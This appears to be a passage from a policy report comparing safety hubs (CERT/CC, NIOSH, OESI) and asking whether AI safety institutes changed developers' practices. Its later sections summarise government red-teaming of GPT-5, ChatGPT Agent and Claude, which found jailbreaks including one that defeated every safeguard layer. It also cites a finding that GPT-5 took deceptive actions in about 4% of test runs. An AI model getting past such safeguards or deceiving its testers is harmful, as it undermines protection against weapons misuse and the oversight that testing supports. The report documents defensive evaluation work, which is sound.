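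The Californian bill SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This gives companies a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also a reason to choose the least demanding certifier, so the state would have to watch the certifiers closely. A second Californian bill, AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. Complaints help when outsiders can tell that an audit was poor, but most cannot see the confidential evidence behind it.

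The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities, give an internal team the power to verify its safety work, submit to an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the process. *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post hostile to the large developers, counts 308 words in the accord and notes that it names no auditor, sets no deadline and has no penalty for a company that does nothing. The accord also doesn't specify who would choose the auditor or what they would test, so a company could meet the auditor clause by hiring a friendly firm to check something easy.

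The blog argues that the signatories already do all four things and would gain if Congress later turned the accord into law and imposed the cost on smaller competitors. The accord mentions possible legislation. But a law can exempt small companies, as California's does by applying to large developers, so the risk to smaller competitors depends on how legislators write it. The more immediate objection is that the accord changed very little if the companies already did these things.

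### What insurers did for car safety

Insurers have more reason than most private bodies to care whether a safety test works, because they pay claims when it doesn't. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crashes cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it introduced the small-overlap test, in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The test imitates a car clipping a tree or an oncoming vehicle. Cars that did well in wider collisions could do badly in this one, because the barrier missed the main structures that absorb the force.

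In the first results, only three of 11 luxury and near-luxury cars earned one of the top two grades. No law required carmakers to respond, but they strengthened passenger compartments, added structures near the corners of the car and extended the side airbags. Researchers at IIHS later found that drivers of cars with the top grade were about 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the bottom grade. Other differences between the cars may explain part of that gap, and IIHS was evaluating a test it had designed. Still, the finding links grades on a private test to deaths on the road, and nobody has measured a similar link between an AI benchmark and real-world harm.

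Some carmakers improved only what the test measured. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that had all earned its top grade on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn that grade again. IIHS began rating the passenger's side the next year. It could close this gap quickly because, as a private body, it needed nobody's permission to change its test and could buy more cars to crash.

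The table compares the conditions that made this work with those for frontier AI.

| Condition | Car crash tests | Tests of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The tester can get the product without the maker's consent | Yes, from a dealer | Usually only after release, and often only through the maker's own service |
| The tested product stays the same | Mostly, until a redesign | The maker can change the model or its safeguards at any time |
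| Buyers see a simple score | Yes, four grades from good to poor | Many scores for ability, but few simple ones for safety |
| Testers can repeat the test fairly | Yes, a car cannot learn the test | Only in part, because a model may have trained on the questions or may recognise a test |
| Records of harm show whether the score matters | Yes, deaths and insurance claims | Few, and the companies hold many of them |

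The shortage of claims data is the hardest of these to fix. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% difference in deaths between two groups of cars that travel the same distance, researchers need about 1,000 deaths in the worse group and 900 in the better one. That many people die on American roads, but waiting for 1,900 AI disasters to learn whether a test predicts them would be unacceptable. Smaller, more frequent harms are a more promising source of data. Insurers could collect claims over leaked customer data or wrong refunds from company chatbots, and within a few years might be able to say which precautions reduce these harms.

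### Can insurers make AI developers more careful?

An insurer can influence a company without publishing ratings, by charging more or refusing cover if a developer or its customers fail a test the insurer has chosen. This works only if the policy covers AI harm, because an insurer that has excluded the risk saves nothing by helping its clients reduce it. Insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI harm from policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject these requests quickly, and to require explicit cover for AI risks in public contracts.

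Insurance also works badly when many clients can suffer the same failure at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If their accidents are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If they all use the same chatbot and one fault would affect every hospital, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims and otherwise has none. The average annual cost is $10 million in both cases, but in the second the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion. It may respond by capping its payouts, which leaves it no financial reason to prevent losses above the cap. Insurers are therefore likely to do more about ordinary product failures than about the catastrophes that worry governments most.

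### Where private bodies need a public hub

Private bodies need little help with problems that customers notice quickly. Developers can warn one another about a new way around safeguards, auditors can check whether a company follows its own procedures, and insurers can learn from frequent claims. A hub that competed with them on these problems would mostly duplicate their work, but it could make that work easier by publishing common definitions, so that all insurers mean the same thing by "incident".

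Private bodies need a hub more when they need methods of testing for rare and severe dangers. Insurers have few claims to learn from, much of the harm falls on third parties, and testers may need secret knowledge about weapons that only governments hold. A developer could pay a private auditor to run such a test, but someone without a stake in the result should decide what counts as passing. Otherwise an industry body could set a pass mark that its members' models already meet.

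They also need a referee, and a hub can be one only if a law or contract gives it the power. Australia's government announced a plan of this sort on 10 November 2026. Under it, frontier developers would have to allow independent evaluation, a new regulator would enforce the rules with significant penalties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a draft law or said which companies it would cover.

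A referee would need to repeat only some audits. In the earlier example, rechecking one audit in four would be enough to make an honest report cheaper for the auditor than a softened one, as long as rechecks always detected softening and the auditor could not predict which audits would be chosen. With 20 audits a year, that means five rechecks, which a small hub could manage if it had the right to see the same confidential records as the auditor.

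## Did earlier public hubs change what industries did?

The United States has paid for safety hubs in other changing industries for decades, long enough for some to have made a visible difference. Three of them worked on software security, nanomaterials and offshore drilling, and none could order a company to do anything. The same five questions apply to each: who paid for and hosted the hub, what practice it issued, how many companies used the practice, whether harm fell, and what would have happened without the hub. The last question is usually the hardest to answer, because nobody can watch the same industry develop without the hub.

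### Software flaws and the 45-day rule

In November 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a program that spread itself across the early internet and overloaded thousands of computers. The people trying to stop it had no central place to share information. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, then paid for one, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centre has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

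Someone who finds a security flaw can tell only the software's vendor, which may take months to write a patch or never write one, or tell everyone, which alerts attackers at the same time as users. CERT/CC (2000) compromised by deciding that, from 9 October 2000, it would publish every reported flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It could publish earlier or later in unusual cases, such as when attackers were already using the flaw or the repair meant changing an established standard. Government Technology reported that the centre would still not publish exploits, the code that shows how to attack a flaw.

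Most guidance has no effect until a company decides to follow it, but CERT/CC applied the 45-day rule itself. If a vendor ignored it, the centre would publish the flaw anyway, and customers would ask why there was no patch. This gave the centre some leverage over vendors, although it had no legal power over them.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested whether publishing a software flaw makes vendors patch it faster. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to find when each flaw was reported, published and patched. They estimated that publication made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than others.

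The later journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), reports a similar increase, of nearly two and a half times. The figure refers to what statisticians call a hazard, the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment if it has not already done so. Medical researchers use the same method to study how long patients survive.

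In an invented example of an increase this size, a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any day while a flaw is secret and a 2.37% chance once it is public. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Average days until a patch | Average days when the flaw is public but has no patch |
|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 100 | 0 |
| Publish after 45 days | 63 | 27 |
| Publish at once | 42 | 42 |

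Immediate publication produces the fastest patches but leaves users exposed to a publicly known flaw for longest. The 45-day rule achieves nearly two-thirds of the gain in speed with less than two-thirds of the exposure. If attackers often find flaws on their own, secrecy protects users less than the last column indicates, and faster publication looks better. The example also leaves out the deadline's effect before day 45, when a vendor may hurry because it knows publication is coming. Comparing patching before and after publication would miss that benefit.

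The study is limited because the published flaws were not chosen at random, so they may differ from unpublished ones in ways the researchers could not measure. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, later modelled how patch times depend on the flaw, the patch, the vendor and the software. A fair comparison has to take such differences into account.

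The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted simple survival curves from the researchers' data for 2001 to 2003 and presented them as at odds with the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. The curves do not necessarily contradict the study. Suppose a vendor patches one flaw on day 5, before anyone has published it, and another on day 80, after publication on day 45. A chart that sorts flaws by whether they became public before the patch will put the quick patch in the secret group and the slow one in the public group, even if publication had no effect. A hazard model can avoid this problem by comparing flaws that are still unpatched on the same day, but the result then depends on the model, so it is less secure than a pattern visible in the raw data.

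At least two of the four researchers worked at Carnegie Mellon, the university that hosts CERT/CC. This may have helped them get good data, but it also means that the best evidence for this hub comes partly from its own university.

There is fairly good evidence that publication changed what vendors did, but the study does not show that users suffered less harm, because it measured patches and not attacks. A patch does not protect users who never install it, and its release can help attackers find the flaw it fixes.

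It is easier to see that the practice spread, although nobody seems to have counted every organisation that follows it. The Open Crypto Audit Project, which checks encryption software, based its policy on CERT's and uses the same 45 days. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* says that 45 to 90 days now seems to be the normal range, and advises both sides to treat a stated period as the start of a negotiation. According to the *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* from HackerOne, which sells services that help companies with disclosure policies, an EU law requires manufacturers of digital products to have a coordinated disclosure policy and to comply fully by December 2027. The law dates from December 2024, 24 years after CERT's rule, and the requirement HackerOne describes does not include a 45-day limit.

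Vendors would have faced some publicity even without CERT/CC. The centre announced its rule on Bugtraq, a mailing list where people had been publishing flaws for years, often without waiting for a patch. The centre's main contribution may have been a predictable deadline that gave vendors time to respond while still putting pressure on them.

Arora and colleagues found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which is one sign that the centre made a further contribution. They suggested that the centre communicated better with vendors and that its analysis of the flaws was useful. But some of the difference would have appeared without the centre's help if it took on more of the severe flaws or dealt more with responsive vendors.

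### Handling nanomaterials at work

Nanomaterials are substances with at least one dimension below about 100 nanometres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a human hair. A familiar substance can behave differently in the body at this size. Grinding a gram of powder into particles a tenth as wide increases its total surface area tenfold, and very small particles can also travel deep into the lungs. Workers who make or handle the powders usually breathe in more of them than customers who buy the finished products.

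The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research body, founded its Nanotechnology Research Center in 2004. NIOSH recommends exposure limits, but a separate regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), has the power to enforce limits.

NIOSH published a draft of its general handling advice, *Approaches to Safe Nanotechnology*, in 2005 and the final version in 2009. The advice applies an older idea from industrial safety, the hierarchy of controls, which puts measures that remove a hazard ahead of those that depend on workers' behaviour. A company that empties bags of dry nanotubes into a mixer could first try to buy them already suspended in liquid, so that less dust gets into the air. If it can't, it should enclose the mixer and draw the air out through a fine filter. Training and shorter shifts come next, and masks come last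 because they fail when people wear them badly.

A company could follow this advice before anyone knew exactly how much dust was dangerous. Setting a numerical limit takes longer, because researchers need evidence of harm at different doses and a reliable way to measure the dust. The table shows when NIOSH issued its limits for three materials. The dates of commercial use are approximate.

| Material | Early commercial use | Recommended limit, averaged over a shift | Year of limit |
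|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrafine titanium dioxide | Sunscreens, by the 1990s | 300 micrograms per cubic metre of air | 2011 |
| Carbon nanotubes and nanofibres | Plastics for car fuel systems, in the 1990s | 1 microgram | 2013 |
| Silver nanomaterials | Antibacterial clothing and appliances, by the mid-2000s | 0.9 micrograms | 2021 |

The nanotube limit is strict, at an average of 1 microgram per cubic metre of air over an eight-hour shift. A worker who spends half an hour in air containing 16 micrograms per cubic metre reaches that average even if the air is clean for the rest of the shift. NIOSH had proposed 7 micrograms in its 2010 draft, partly because its measuring method could not reliably detect less, and lowered the limit after the method improved. One small manufacturer would have had little reason to pay for this useful work.

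In 2013 the regulator OSHA advised employers to keep to NIOSH's recommended limits for nanotubes and ultrafine titanium dioxide, but it did not make the limits binding or attach penalties to them.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many companies followed the advice. *Health and Safety Practices in the Nanomaterials Workplace* (Conti and colleagues, 2008) found that companies mostly handled nanomaterials the same way as ordinary chemicals. *Governance Implications of Nanomaterials Companies' Inconsistent Risk Perceptions and Safety Practices* (Engeman and colleagues, 2012) surveyed companies in 14 countries. Most said a lack of information was a significant obstacle to taking special precautions for nanomaterials, yet they also reported practices that conflicted with widely available guidance. The researchers concluded that guidance was not reaching the industry.

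That is discouraging, although it isn't direct evidence of how much influence NIOSH had. The sample was international, and the answers date from around 2010, when NIOSH had only recently published the final version of its advice. But companies that volunteer for a safety survey are probably more careful than those that don't, so practice in the whole industry may have been worse.

National Law Review reports that NIOSH's centre later surveyed companies' practices to assess the impact of its guidance. If a survey asks companies whether they have read the guidance and whether they use enclosed equipment, the answers can show what companies do but can't easily show why they do it.

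| | Read the guidance | Had not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies using enclosures | 36 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| Small companies using enclosures | 4 of 10 | 16 of 40 |
| All companies using enclosures | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

In these invented figures, 90% of large companies and 40% of small ones use enclosures whether or not they have read the guidance, so it made no difference to either group. Readers look far more careful than non-readers overall because large companies were more likely both to read the guidance and to own the equipment. To find an effect, researchers would need to compare similar companies, and preferably know what each one did before the guidance came out.

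In August 2014, ten years after founding the centre, NIOSH asked the research organisation RAND for a better way to evaluate it. *Nanomaterial Safety in the Workplace* (Landree, Miyake and Greenfield, 2015) describes a pilot project to develop a method that would go beyond counting publications and patents. The project used a logic model, a diagram of the steps by which a programme is supposed to produce its results. The National Academies' *Evaluating Occupational Health and Safety Research Programs* had earlier set out such a model for NIOSH's research. It ran from goals and money through research activities to their results, and included outside factors that NIOSH does not control.

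For nanotubes, the steps might be that NIOSH publishes a limit in a bulletin, a trade association repeats it in a handbook, a factory manager reads the handbook and buys an enclosure, the air gets cleaner, and fewer workers fall ill. Academic citation counts would show only how often other researchers used the bulletin, so RAND also looked for evidence in grey literature (reports and manuals published outside academic journals), at professional events and through contact with the people the research was meant to help.

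This approach can show where the guidance stopped having an effect. If handbooks mention the limit but factories have bought no equipment, the problem is probably cost or motivation rather than ignorance. It is less useful for showing what would have happened without the guidance, since a factory may have planned to buy the enclosure before its manager read the handbook. RAND's project also tested a method and did not estimate how many workers the guidance protected.

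It is even harder to establish whether illness fell, because lung diseases caused by dust often take many years to appear and workers move between jobs. A fall in dust exposure would be a more practical sign of success, since researchers can measure it sooner. They would still need measurements from before the guidance, ideally from a mix of companies and not only those that invite researchers in.

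### A research institute for offshore drilling

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. A federal advisory committee recommended a research institute in 2012, and in 2013 the offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), established the Ocean Energy Safety Institute (OESI). BSEE's *Ocean Energy Safety Institute 2021-2026* gives this history, but the bureau's current web page, *Ocean Energy Safety Institute (OESI)*, says that the first Trump administration began the institute in 2020.

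A process safety centre at Texas A&M University ran the institute with the University of Texas and the University of Houston. BSEE gave it $5 million over five years. The institute's job was to bring together universities, companies, government and other organisations to share knowledge and do research. The White House budget office's page *OESI (Ocean Energy Safety Institute)* calls it a source of unbiased, independent information with no regulatory authority over the industry.

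The second agreement was much larger. In 2021 BSEE and the Department of Energy offered up to $40 million over five years and added offshore wind and marine energy, such as wave power, to the institute's work. The Department of the Interior's *Interior and Energy Departments Continue Efforts to Advance Offshore Safety* (2021) announced that Texas A&M's engineering research agency would continue to run the institute. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists commitments of $23.8 million from the federal government and $7.5 million from other sources by September 2025, and shows the agreement running until May 2029.

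BSEE writes that the institute works on problems that need a collective solution and that individual companies are unlikely to pay for, because they would see no direct or immediate return. This case for public funding is almost the textbook spillover argument.

In its early years the institute mostly held meetings and trained people. OMB lists ten forums, on subjects such as human error, alarms and well control. The institute also published a draft paper on real-time monitoring, which lets people follow data from a drilling operation as it happens. In 2018 it turned this work into a course for BSEE's inspectors and engineers in New Orleans. The course may have changed how the regulator inspects rigs, which could have affected companies, but OMB gives no evidence of either.

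The oil producer Hilcorp asked the institute to carry out research, and in November 2017 the institute held a workshop at which experts reviewed work on how efficiently mixtures of oil and gas burn. The request shows that at least one company thought the institute could be useful, but not that Hilcorp or anyone else changed a procedure afterwards.

The institute now spends more on research projects. It chose 10 of 41 oil and gas proposals, for about $3.9 million in total (OESI, 2023). Two years later it chose 14 of 91 proposals across all its fields, for about $5.5 million, or roughly $390,000 each (OESI, 2025). Only five of the 14 concern oil and gas, at about $2 million in total.

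One of those five, at Louisiana State University, is about detecting kicks early. A kick is an unexpected flow of gas into a well during drilling, and it can turn into a blowout if the crew does not control it. Existing methods can take several minutes to detect a kick and may miss small ones. The researchers want to find out whether instruments already on the drilling equipment could use sound to detect gas within seconds or minutes. The work is relevant to preventing another Deepwater Horizon, but it is still a feasibility study. BSEE had asked the institute to help with a public forum on early kick detection in 2017, eight years before this grant.

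Some projects have a plausible route into practice. The American Bureau of Shipping, which sets and enforces technical rules for ships and offshore structures, leads four of the 14 projects, worth about a third of the money, and could put useful results into its own rules. One of its projects may also contribute to an international safety guide for marine energy. Offshore Engineer's *Add Energy Secures Funding for Blowout Event Research* describes an earlier project to standardise how engineers analyse the consequences of a blowout. Add Energy says it has delivered more than 1,800 plans for dealing with blowouts, so the new method could spread through the company's own work.

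All of these are hopes about what companies will do later. No public account of the institute gives the number of companies that have changed a practice because of it, and no outside evaluation of its effect appears to be public. The institute publishes annual reports, most recently in June 2026, but these are not independent evaluations. OESI's *Innovation & Technology Development* describes them as progress updates for current and potential members. The budget office's page does not link to any oversight reports on the programme.

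The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) found that offshore work has become safer since 2010, according to a summary in Safety+Health, *More than a decade after Deepwater Horizon, report looks at offshore oil*. But OESI was a small part of what changed after the disaster. The government also created BSEE and brought in new safety rules, and the industry founded its own safety body. Any of these could explain the improvement. The report also found "little evidence" that companies were working together on safety culture, which is close to the job OESI had been given.

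In an earlier report, published three years after OESI was founded, the National Academies called on the industry to set up an independent safety organisation that would not lobby, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). This suggests that the reviewers did not think the existing bodies were enough. It doesn't prove that OESI had failed, because an organisation of companies would do a somewhat different job from a university institute.

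### Was it the advice or the leverage?

The three hubs give very different answers to the five questions.

| | CERT/CC | NIOSH's nanotechnology centre | OESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and host | US government; Carnegie Mellon | US government research institute | Mostly US government; Texas A&M |
| Main practice | Publish a flaw after 45 days | Handling advice and exposure limits | Forums, training and research projects |
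| Use by companies | Others copied the policy; no full count | Patchy in early surveys | No count found |
| Effect on harm | Faster patches, but effect on attacks unknown | Unknown | Industry safer, but cause unclear |
| Without the hub | Some publicity anyway, with less predictable timing | Ordinary chemical precautions | New rules and an industry body anyway |

The best evidence of changed behaviour is for CERT/CC, which also had the most direct leverage. It could publish a flaw without the vendor's consent, much as car insurers could publish poor crash-test grades without the manufacturer's. NIOSH's limits could have gained authority from a regulator, OSHA, but OSHA repeated two of them only as recommendations. OESI reports to the regulator's director and has trained the regulator's staff, but a company that ignores one of OESI's papers faces no obvious consequence.

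None of the three relied mainly on procurement, in which a large buyer requires a practice before it will sign a contract. NIST's cryptographic standards are a better example of this, because federal agencies have to use them and suppliers that want government contracts must therefore comply.

The comparison gives some evidence that leverage works, but very little that advice doesn't. Software patches have public release dates, so researchers can measure a change of a few weeks. A factory's decision to enclose a mixer may leave no public record, so NIOSH could have improved many people's working conditions without any researcher being able to detect it.

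The hubs also asked for changes that differed in cost. A software vendor can often repair a flaw with a few days of programming and send the patch to every customer over the internet. Enclosing a production line costs more, and new equipment for a deepwater rig may cost more still. Even if all three hubs had the same power to publicise bad practice, software vendors might have responded fastest because their fixes cost the least. With only three cases, which differ in at least three ways (leverage, cost and ease of measurement), comparing them cannot separate the effect of each difference.

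A company will probably make a specific repair sooner if a hub sets a public deadline for it and the company is able to do the work. The patch study supports this fairly well. The evidence on general handling advice and research forums is too limited to show whether they succeeded or failed.

### The hubs nobody studies

These cases may also give too favourable an impression of hubs, because all three have survived. A hub that lost its funding after two years would leave fewer documents and attract fewer researchers. Suppose a country founds 30 hubs and 10 of them change what companies do. If eight of those 10 survive but only five of the other 20 do, 62% of the survivors will be successes, although only a third of all the hubs were. Survival isn't always a sign of success, though. OESI has received much more money since 2021 without any published evidence that it changed companies' behaviour.

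Disasters create a different bias, because governments often set up a hub just after one, when the following years are likely to be better anyway. If a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon has a 2% chance of happening each year, the ten years after one have an 82% chance of passing without another, even if nobody improves anything. A hub set up at the start of that decade could easily get credit for a safe period that was due to luck.

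Better evaluation would help with both problems, but it seems uncommon even where much money and many lives are at stake. NIOSH commissioned its pilot method only after its centre had been running for a decade. BSEE, the offshore regulator, had trouble measuring its own work, let alone that of the institute it funded. Daily Energy Insider reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found BSEE had tried several times to introduce performance measures and stopped, partly because it lacked the data. Auditors later recognised an improvement. Energy Workforce, a trade association, reported in *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021) that BSEE had carried out more than 180 reform actions and built a dashboard to track their effects.

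Evidence is scarce for ordinary reasons. A hub that gives its guidance away may not know who has read it, and companies may not want to tell a government body that they ignored its advice. The accidents that matter most are rare, so a real improvement can take decades to show up in the statistics. Evaluation also takes money from research, and a disappointing result could cost a hub its next grant. Forums and publications are much easier to count, which is probably why so many annual reports focus on them.

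A hub usually releases its guidance to everyone on the same day, which leaves no group for comparison. It could avoid some of this problem by publishing the guidance for all but choosing at random which companies get a visit or free training first. After a year, researchers would compare those companies' practices with those of companies still on the waiting list. If 30% of the waiting companies used a practice and the visits raised that to 45%, the study would need about 160 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The nanomaterials or software industry might have enough companies, but an industry with a dozen would not.

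In a small industry, dated records are more useful. The patch study was possible because people had recorded when the vendor learned of each flaw, when the public learned of it, and when the patch came out. An AI institute that reports a weakness to a developer could easily record the same three dates. It would then at least know how long repairs take, and could start to study whether publication makes them faster.

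## Have AI safety institutes changed what developers do?

Most AI safety institutes have no legal power over developers, so their influence depends on what developers choose to do. The weakest evidence of influence is a company mentioning an institute in a document. Stronger evidence is a company or another tester adopting an institute's tool or method, and stronger still is a company fixing a product or changing a decision because of an institute's finding. The strongest evidence would be a fall in harm from AI. In each case, it also matters who reports the change and whether it would have happened without the institute.

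### Mentions and numbers of tests

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists AISI, CAISI and the private tester METR among the organisations that have tested its models, but does not report what they found or what Anthropic did about it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety document published with the model in August 2025, reports that both government institutes tested the model's abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. The passage on their work gives no scores for those abilities, but it describes what AISI found when it attacked the safeguards.

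AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review*, by its director, Beaumont (2025). This figure doesn't show whether the tests led developers to change any of those models. Beaumont says that developers keep coming back because the tests are rigorous and realistic, but they may also want good relations with a government that could regulate them.

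### Who uses Inspect?

In May 2024 AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use for free. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have contributed to its code and that a companion collection holds over 200 ready-made tests. It names two important users: METR, which built its own testing platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research, a London company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Other governments' institutions also use the software, but the institute does not name them. Beaumont adds that companies use AISI's tools, but does not name them either.

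The named users are therefore organisations that test models, and none of them is a frontier developer. This is still real uptake, and Apollo's case is fairly convincing because it already had working software and switching had drawbacks. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists several, including less control over the design and more complexity than Apollo needed. Apollo switched after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken it months to build. Without Inspect, Apollo would presumably have kept testing with its old software and spent those months building the features itself.

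Inspect may also affect developers indirectly. Apollo tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and found that it took deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI published those figures. Apollo now builds all its new tests on Inspect, so a British government tool probably helps produce some of the evidence that developers publish about their own products, though that evidence may not change what they do.

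### Repairs to ChatGPT and Claude

The best evidence that safety institutes have changed products comes from work on safeguards in 2025. That May, AISI began testing the protections meant to stop OpenAI's products from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Testing continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated rounds in which AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it, with meetings about once a week.

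AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. According to OpenAI, some led to engineering changes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of the programs that look for dangerous content. OpenAI does not say how many reports led to each kind of change, and it does not claim to have fixed every flaw.

OpenAI's documents do not support a 2026 claim by CEPA, a think tank, that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. The dozen reports came from work on ChatGPT Agent as well as GPT-5. The flaws let a tester obtain answers that OpenAI forbids, but those answers would not necessarily enable someone to build a weapon. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological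 harm, but treated the model as if it could, as a precaution.

The claim about timing is also wrong, or at least premature, because AISI's testing led to a repair but did not delay GPT-5's release. AISI had found several jailbreaks, meaning ways to get past a model's safeguards, and one defeated every layer of protection. The system card, published on the day of the release, says that this one "is being patched". OpenAI argued that the remaining danger was small, because anyone developing the same attack would have set off many alarms and eventually lost their account.

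In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which was already on sale. A skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computers the agent was working on and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI's staff at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then found a way that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed both within one business day.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's account. Both institutes had tested successive versions of the programs that guard Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, and Anthropic patched weaknesses they found. After one finding, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, not only the specific attack. This may be the most valuable change in either account, since a new structure can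 also stop attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Nearly all of these details come from the two companies. AISI's statement at the time, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts. AISI and the companies all benefit if the partnership seems productive, and outsiders cannot check the flaw reports, which would be unsafe to publish in full. OpenAI's admission about the unfinished patch is easier to believe than the praise around it, because it doesn't make OpenAI look good. None of the accounts describes a company delaying or cancelling a release because of an institute's findings.

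### Would the companies have found the flaws anyway?

OpenAI also paid for or arranged other tests of GPT-5's biological safeguards, so readers can compare what different testers found. FAR.AI is a research organisation, and Gray Swan runs a public platform on which people compete to break models.

| Testers | Effort | Ways past some of the protections | Ways past all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 people with biology PhDs, hired by OpenAI | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 reports, 3 of them with practically useful information | None of those 3 |
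| FAR.AI | 80 hours in a week | Several | One possible, but the model's answers became much worse |
| Gray Swan's participants | 28,367 attempts | 277 reports | None in a sample of 60 |
| AISI | Hours not given; May to August | Several | One, with no loss of quality reported |

AISI found a serious flaw that the other three groups had missed, even though OpenAI had hired capable people to look for such flaws. This is decent evidence that AISI made a difference.

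AISI's success is weaker evidence that the tester had to be a government institute. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes and versions of the model without some of its guardrails, let it see how the monitoring programs reasoned, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. FAR.AI had one week and used the ordinary interface for software developers. AISI may have succeeded because of its staff, its extra time or its better access. OpenAI could have given a private tester the same time and access, but the staff are harder to replace if the work depends on secret knowledge about weapons.

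CyberScoop reported that within a week of GPT-5's release, several outside groups claimed to have found significant weaknesses in it. One of them, the security firm NeuralTrust, said it had got past the base model's safeguards. These claims concerned the model in general, not the full set of biological protections, but they suggest that somebody would have found many of the flaws eventually, and that an institute mostly helps by finding them before the public has the product. The gain was smaller for the two ChatGPT Agent flaws, because customers already had that product.

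The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, is a better example of the value of government knowledge, although it is not an AI institute. It worked with Anthropic on a program that recognises dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. A company could hardly have learned on its own which nuclear questions are worrying, since much of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the program is already checking Claude's conversations and that early results look good. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum.

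### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, includes one measurement of how much safeguards have improved. It compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. A universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests, in this case about biology. The expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and over 7 hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

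The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an improvement "between model generations", which suggests two successive models from one company. The Trends Report does not name the systems or say that one company made both. If two companies made them, part of the gap may come from one developer taking more care than the other. AISI found such differences even among very recent models. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

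Two systems out of more than 30 are also too few to establish a trend. AISI broke the earlier one quickly partly through luck, because a publicly known weakness worked on it. But AISI's experts had probably become better at jailbreaking during those six months, so the gap might have been even larger if their skill had stayed the same. Biology is among the best-defended subjects. AISI usually found it much easier to get harmful answers on other subjects, and it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

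The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them. Using data from a public competition, AISI compared models' ability, measured by a hard science test, with their resistance to attacks. Ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes progress in safeguards to extra layers of protection, such as Anthropic's screening programs, and to faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks.

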